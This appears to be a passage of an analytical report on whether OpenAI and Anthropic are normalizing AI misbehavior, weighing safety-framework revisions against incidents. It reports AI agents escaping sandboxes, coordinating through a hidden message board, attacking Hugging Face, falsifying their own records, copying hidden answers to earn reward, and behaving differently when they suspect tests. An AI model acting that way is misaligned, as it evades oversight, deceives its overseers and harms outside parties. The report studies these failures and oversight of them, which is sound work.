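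There is also evidence against a company-wide shift, because at least one part of OpenAI still treated an escape as a reason to stop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a different internal model, which staff had told to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted the results on a public website. After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. It published the account on July 20, several weeks after restoring access, so the pause probably came in June or earlier.

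That episode also makes the June 27 decision harder to defend. Earlier models had given up when they met the same obstacle, but this was little evidence of how models trained to persist would behave, such as the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. As in the worked example of the 24 safe trials, a clean record under old conditions could not rule out a high risk under new ones. By late June OpenAI had probably seen a failure under the new conditions, though the on-call responders may not have heard about it.

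### Never noticed

After the incident, OpenAI searched the records of millions of runs. It found that during one of the training runs behind the main model, agents had probed their surroundings more and more. Unauthorized messages had not become much more common, but serious ones, such as those sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. The training had also rewarded some of this behavior, including a case in which an agent broke into a hidden program and copied the answer it was supposed to work out.

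The forbidden shortcut became more common because it produced correct results, which the training process rewarded as its designers had specified. This resembles normalization, but no person had looked at the shortcut and judged it acceptable.

The rising trend is also easier to see now than it was in June. OpenAI says it tuned its search to find the kinds of behavior that occurred in the incident. In May, staff would have had to choose what to count without knowing which behavior would matter. That is a reasonable defence against the charge that they ignored the trend, but it doesn't answer the criticism that they should have been monitoring these runs.

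Anthropic, another AI developer, had overlooked similar events. After the Hugging Face disclosure, it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Those six, the earliest from April, amount to about one run in 23,500, so someone reading a few hundred runs at random would almost certainly have found none of them.

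OpenAI wrote in its report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. That is fair for the training trend, which nobody had measured, but less convincing for June 27. Knowing the outcome makes the responders' decision to continue the run that day look worse, but they had considered stopping it without the benefit of hindsight.

### How surprising was it?

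Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR investigators, has described being wrong about several basic facts when the investigation began. Cotra had assumed from OpenAI's first announcement that a few agents had escaped separately, and thought that news reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be garbled. Cotra also expected that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal answers, and did not expect them to have tried so hard to falsify their own records.

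Cotra's surprise is good evidence that the scale and organisation of the attack were hard to foresee. Cotra works for the organisation that compiled the catalogue of 44 incidents, and already knew that the attack had happened. Because hindsight bias makes events seem more predictable than they were, an expert who admits to being surprised is more credible than one who claims to have expected the attack.

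Staff involved in testing and security, by contrast, were "unsurprised" but "freaked out", according to a Financial Times report excerpted by OODA Loop. Some of the newspaper's sources also said that OpenAI had been warned its training methods could lead to a hacking incident. These people may have had better information than Cotra, because they could have known about the earlier escapes. But they spoke anonymously after the event, and nobody has published a dated copy of the warning. Until someone does, the warning deserves less weight than Roger Boisjoly's memo about the booster seals.

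Cotra's surprise therefore counts against the accident claim. Few people outside OpenAI could have predicted in June that hundreds of agents would organise an attack on another company. The surprise has little bearing on the warrant claim, because Cotra had not seen the June 27 alert. The responders who had seen it didn't need to foresee an attack on Hugging Face to find out why isolated agents were communicating.

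### What the public record cannot settle

Almost everything known about who saw what comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues could not check it, because their agreement with the company excluded the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of its safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation. They concentrated on July 7 to July 13. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that, apart from the removals they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their report is therefore a good independent source on what the agents did, but not on what the staff decided.

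They advise some caution even about the agents. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read them. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained commands that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments.

OpenAI hasn't said whether the team that saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May reported what it saw. This is the largest gap in the public account. If the team's members decided the behavior was acceptable, normalization may have begun a month before the June alert. If they reported it and the report never reached the security leaders, communication failed, as it did at NASA when Marshall did not tell the next level up about the launch constraint on the booster seals.

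OpenAI's account of June 27 may also reflect hindsight. OpenAI reports that responders linked the alert to agents using a message board, but also that the leaders of the July 5 response didn't know the board existed. These can both be true if the information stayed with the on-call staff. But the responders may have seen only some odd files, which OpenAI later recognized as a message board and described that way in August. In that case, the responders accepted a much weaker signal than the one OpenAI describes.

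The original incident ticket would show which it was, and might also give the reason for letting the test continue. To judge whether that decision was typical, an outsider would also need the other alerts that OpenAI's responders cleared in May and June, including those that led to nothing.

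## Are AI developers normalizing misbehavior or updating soundly?

The decision to let a test continue on June 27, 2026, involved a few responders at one company. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, that the companies building the most capable AI systems work under the same conditions that preceded the Challenger disaster, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. In their view, a company can follow all its safety procedures and still drift toward failure, because people come to accept the danger while following the procedures.

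### The charge

Barkett and colleagues name four conditions. Production pressure comes from competition among a handful of developers and from rivalry between the United States and China. They think this pressure has reversed the burden of proof, so that people who want to delay a model must show it is dangerous, when people who want to release it should have to show it is safe. Past success also reassures developers. When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster after release, the company becomes more confident in both the model and the tests, and judges the next model from that baseline.

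They also describe "structural secrecy", Vaughan's term for how dividing work between teams keeps information from the people who need it, even if nobody is hiding anything. OpenAI's account of its July 5 response fits this, because the leaders of that response did not know about the agents' message board. Finally, independent oversight is weak. AI developers write their own limits, test their own models against them and decide what to do about the results. Barkett and colleagues compare this with the Federal Aviation Administration's reliance on Boeing employees for much of the safety analysis of the 737 MAX.

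These conditions are easy to find at AI companies. But they are supposed to cause normalization, so finding them doesn't show that normalization has happened. Barkett and colleagues examined three disasters and no organizations that stayed safe, and they acknowledge that their cases don't show how often such conditions lead to failure.

Safety researchers have resigned in public, companies have rewritten their safety frameworks, and models that do well in tests have misbehaved in use. Barkett and colleagues accept that all of this is as consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions as it is with normalization. They also note that AI developers are far more aware of the risks than NASA or Boeing were.

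Barkett and colleagues propose a partial way to distinguish learning from normalization of deviance. If a company is learning, changes to its safety framework should follow new safety information. If it is normalizing deviance, the changes should follow competitors' moves, its procedures should become more permissive, and clauses that let it adjust to its rivals should become more entrenched. They leave the test to future research, but the documents it requires are public.

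The dates of revisions and rival releases can't show on their own whether a developer is normalizing misbehavior or updating soundly. Suppose a company's rivals together make 12 major releases a year, at random times. A revision published on any given day would have about a 63 percent chance of falling within 30 days after one of those releases, even if the company had ignored them all. A rival's release can also be relevant to safety, because a dangerous model on the market changes the risks everyone faces. A fair test therefore has to compare the old and new wording and examine the reasons the company gave.

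### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

Before OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, on April 15, 2025, the company had said it would not release a model that it rated above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI took safeguards into account in that rating, so it could still release a model with a dangerous ability if it could contain that ability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the low and medium capability levels and kept High and Critical. Before OpenAI releases a model with High capability, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal advisory group judges whether they do, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. The new rule may permit much the same releases as the old one, but it is harder to audit, because an outsider who could once compare a model's rating with the "medium" threshold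 now has to assess a judgment about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

The revision also contained a clause of the kind that Barkett and colleagues associate with normalization. It allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

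These are real restrictions, but several developers could each satisfy the condition while their standards fell together. Once one dangerous system is available, a second may add little to the overall risk, and a third still less. Each developer would be comparing its step with a world that the last step had already made more dangerous, much as the shuttle engineers compared new damage with damage they had already accepted.

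OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to changes among the leading developers. It gives broader reasons for the revision as a whole: stronger models would need planned safeguards, releases had become more frequent, more companies were building advanced models, and OpenAI had learned from experience. Only the last is clearly information about safety. Fortune reported criticism of the clause, and those who responded to it included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

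OpenAI also stopped requiring tests of how well its models could persuade people. It argued that society as a whole had to deal with the problem, and that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the same revision, however, it began tracking models' ability to speed up AI research as a separate category and promised separate reports on how well its safeguards worked.

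A clause that permits lower standards is weaker evidence of normalization than a decision to lower them. When Astra became the first model to approach the Critical level, in August 2026, OpenAI responded by announcing stronger safeguards. Astra was also a test of two other statements in the 2025 framework. OpenAI had written that it would halt further development of a model with Critical cybersecurity capability until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

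OpenAI determined on August 7 that Astra might have reached the Critical level. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some Astra training met the company's new security requirements, while a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused. OpenAI was still rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later.

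OpenAI may have followed its rule about halting development, because it had defined stricter requirements by August 18. But the 2025 framework did not define what would be adequate at the Critical level, so OpenAI was applying a standard it had to write when the model already existed. A standard written then is more exposed to production pressure than one written a year earlier.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

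The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was published in September 2023 and required stricter safeguards for more capable models. If the company fell behind on the safeguards, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original text quoted by PC Gamer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

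Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the stricter measures "unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, in which case it would delay until it matched them. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is also when a promise to pause would hurt Anthropic the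 most.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a security standard, designed to stop the most capable state attackers, that a RAND report had called "currently not possible". Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

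In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw this as a broken promise, and that some concluded that no AI developer's safety commitments were worth much. Mowshowitz thought competitive pressure alone was too simple an explanation for the change, though it didn't seem wrong to him.

Anthropic's reasons do not include evidence that its models had become less dangerous. If anything, its evidence on biological weapons had become more worrying. Its models could now pass most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, though it couldn't show that the risk was high. This added uncertainty is a poor reason to weaken a safeguard.

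The better argument for the revision is Anthropic's view that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. This could be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic accounts for two of the ten units of risk that all developers create. A pause would reduce the total unless it increased the other developers' eight units by at least a quarter. Anthropic did not estimate that increase when it announced the revision. It also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It therefore changed the commitment because of a forecast about its competitors, which counts toward normalization on the test that Barkett and colleagues propose.

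The revision still differs from the shuttle decisions in one respect. NASA's engineers reinterpreted damage as acceptable, but Anthropic did not declare the danger acceptable. It kept the stricter measures as recommendations and promised to publish where its practice falls short of them. It also rejected the option of defining its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Readers can still compare the company's practice with a demanding standard, although the company no longer promises to meet that standard unilaterally.

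### Changes that no competitor prompted

Two smaller revisions fit neither side of the proposed test. One changed how often Anthropic must evaluate its models. Its first policy required evaluations at least every three months, and in 2024 it finished a round three days late. According to Anthropic (2026), the company's public history of the policy, it extended the interval to six months that October because the shorter one encouraged rushed and less thorough testing. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, and its explanation is plausible. But the extension followed a missed deadline, and the company cited neither a competitor nor evidence that the models posed less risk.

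On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. It activated the standard for the first time that same month. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the misuse it feared was more likely to come from many users getting around a model's safeguards. This argument about risk may be right, but the timing raises the question of whether Anthropic could have met the original standard.

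An organisation can loosen a standard because it is struggling to comply, whatever its competitors are doing. Alaska Airlines lengthened the interval between wear checks on the jackscrew partly because it wanted more time between major inspections. Researchers running the test should therefore record missed deadlines and upcoming requirements as well as competitive events and safety findings. They should also judge whether each revision is looser or stricter before learning its date or the company's name, since anyone who already believes that developers are normalizing misbehavior may read ambiguous wording as loosening.

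### Changes that made standards stricter

Anthropic also added requirements in 2026. Version 3.0 committed it to publishing an assessment of its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

In the assessment published in August, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of AI models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents involving its own models (SC Media, *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*, 2026). It also disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 11 months of contractors' work, covering 133 million exchanges, and downgraded a verdict it had given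 in February (Constantin, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). An auditor who compared only the published policies would not have discovered that the filters were off. By downgrading its own verdict after discovering a fault, the company gave a good example of learning.

OpenAI made its most important changes after the Hugging Face incident. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and isolated risky research more strictly. It extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

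The rule for serious alerts is more revealing than the cost. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Before this rule, on June 27, its responders let a test continue after seeing that agents had found an unapproved way to communicate. The new rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Barkett and colleagues think competition has reversed that burden.

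The changes described so far, and one that followed in November, fall into a pattern.

| Date | Developer | Change | Direction | What it followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Evaluation interval extended from three months to six | Looser | A missed deadline and concern about rushed tests |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Safeguards may be adjusted if a rival has weaker ones | Looser | Growing competition |
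| May 2025 | Anthropic | Sophisticated insiders excluded from a security standard | Looser | A new assessment of the threat, shortly before the standard applied |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Commitment to pause limited to two situations | Looser | Expected competition, slow governments and ambiguous tests |
| February to April 2026 | Anthropic | Regular risk reports and more outside review | Stricter | Experience with earlier policies |
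| August 2026 | OpenAI | Wider monitoring, stronger isolation and paused training | Stricter | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's capabilities |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | One risk rating raised | More cautious | Incidents involving its own models |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | General release of new advanced models paused | Stricter | Concern that safety work was falling behind |

None of the four looser standards followed evidence that models had behaved better than expected. Most of the stricter ones followed bad news. The companies have therefore learned from incidents, but they have also loosened commitments for other reasons. The list is too short and selective for statistical analysis, and OpenAI told reporters that its August changes were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach.

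The two developers have also loosened mostly written commitments, while their most burdensome stricter changes are to current practice. A company can reverse a practice more quietly than a published promise. The two may be acting more cautiously than a year ago while giving outsiders weaker commitments to hold them to.

### When a model misbehaves less often

The charge concerns misbehavior as well as paperwork, and one measured kind of misbehavior has become much rarer. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1 percent of test scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If these figures reflect how the models behave in real work,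 Anthropic has good reason to worry less about this fault.

But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behavior outside tests harder to predict. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed as a limitation of its assessment the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

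If Mythos 5.2 were just as inclined as Mythos 5 to leave the sandbox but behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test, it would have to suspect one in about 92 percent of the scenarios to score 3.1 percent (1 − 3.1 ÷ 39). That proportion is high but not absurd. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version considered the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

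This extreme explanation is probably wrong. A model can mention that it may be in a test without changing what it does. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3 percent in Anthropic's test, almost the same as Mythos 5.2, although it apparently mentioned this possibility less often. That suggests Anthropic has at least partly reduced the behavior itself. Better evidence would come from the scenarios in which Mythos 5.2 didn't mention that it might be in a test, and from records of how often it exceeds its limits during real work inside the company.

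The number of incidents can also rise while the rate falls. The rate fell by a factor of about 12.6, so if Mythos 5.2 gets 13 times as many opportunities to leave its sandbox as Mythos 5 did, it will leave more often in total. Companies are giving agents longer tasks and running more agents at once, so the number of opportunities could conceivably grow that much.

Whether 3.1 percent is low enough depends on the standard. It looks excellent compared with 39 percent, but a sandbox is meant to keep the model inside it. An organisation that compares each new model only with the last one could come to accept a few escapes in every hundred opportunities without deciding that this rate was tolerable. Anthropic could guard against this by stating what rate would stop a release before it tests the next model.

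### Was the alarm matched by action?

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), who think society can manage AI much as it has managed other technologies, give the best argument against the charge of normalization. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they point out that the misbehavior became widely known while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. The public reaction was "fierce" even though the harm was relatively small, and people who have come to accept a danger as normal do not usually react that way.

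This is good evidence that society has not normalized the misbehavior, but Vaughan's concept concerns the people who approve the work. Outsiders can be furious about something insiders treat as routine. The evidence also suffers from selection bias, because people can cite only the failures that somebody discovered. Agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to falsify their records. If another group of agents had succeeded, its behavior would be missing from the evidence that failures come to light early.

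Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control their agents, and that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a model's release. They think that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that more capable agents will require better ones. They are only cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with what agents can do, given the right investment and policies. They leave open whether the outcry will change how companies behave.

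Insiders have also expressed alarm. In July 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. They asked the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown and warned that AI capabilities could outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. After the details of the Hugging Face attack became public, Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, wrote that the right response was to act as if the attack had happened to Anthropic.

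The letter makes it hard to argue that the leaders of these companies have stopped seeing the danger. It is weaker evidence about their decisions, because people can be sincerely worried and still continue if they believe their competitors will. The signers asked for a government-coordinated slowdown, and this did not commit any of their employers to slowing down alone.

Some action followed. OpenAI paused training and added monitoring, which was expensive and, by its own account, delayed its research. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November, the company began letting four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, work inside it to assess its models and safeguards. Anthropic has also taken in outside evaluators. These arrangements only partly address the weak oversight that Barkett and colleagues describe, because Barkett and colleagues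 recommend evaluators whose access does not depend on the developer's cooperation.

On November 30, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company did this voluntarily, nine months after giving up its general commitment to pause, so competitive pressure evidently had not made caution impossible.

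The new pause is narrower than the 2023 commitment, however, because it covers general release rather than training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to slow AI development but still describes stopping or pausing it as infeasible and undesirable. In August, Anthropic's staff were already making heavy use of an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also running in internal tests, so a pause in releases would not have stopped them. OpenAI's restrictions on research work are better suited to the danger from unreleased models.

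OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first determining that it might have Critical capability. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. It had strengthened the model's protections and limited access to its most powerful cyber tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI thus responded to that finding by adding protections and proceeding with the release, though the short delay doesn't prove that the safeguards were inadequate.

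### How far the record supports each claim

The claim that AI developers' standards have shifted is well supported for their written commitments. In 2023 Anthropic's policy required it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, and in 2026 it limited that commitment to two situations. Anyone can see this change by comparing the two documents, without waiting for an accident. The evidence of a shift at OpenAI is weaker because its old and new rules measure different things, but it added a clause allowing it to adjust its safeguards when a rival's are weaker.

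There is much less evidence that either company now accepts misbehavior it once rejected. The best example is still OpenAI's decision of June 27, and the company has since adopted a rule that would probably have reversed it. A fall from 39 percent to 3.1 percent is progress, even if the true improvement is smaller. Anyone who says that developers are "normalizing misbehavior" should therefore specify whether they mean the models' conduct or the companies' promises, because the public evidence for the claim is much stronger for the promises.

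Whether each change was warranted has to be judged case by case. Anthropic did not justify its retreat from the pause commitment with evidence of lower risk, and its argument that pausing alone would make the world less safe depends on an effect that nobody has measured. The change is therefore unproven, but not necessarily wrong. Anthropic made a stronger case for excluding sophisticated insiders, because it explained why they mattered less to the specific harms the standard was meant to prevent. It is also reasonable for Anthropic to worry less about Mythos 5.2 than about Mythos 5, as long as it does not assume the whole improvement is real before checking the model's behavior outside tests.

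The claim about accidents has the least support. Barkett and colleagues show that AI developers share some conditions with organisations that had disasters, but nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster from this resemblance without knowing how many similar organisations avoided one. The Hugging Face attack shows that agents can cause real damage outside the company that runs them, which makes a worse incident easier to imagine but isn't evidence that the changes to the two frameworks will cause one.

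Outsiders will be able to apply the test again when Anthropic ends its pause and resumes general release. The company may justify the decision by explaining which safety measures have caught up and how it knows, or by pointing to what its competitors released in the meantime.
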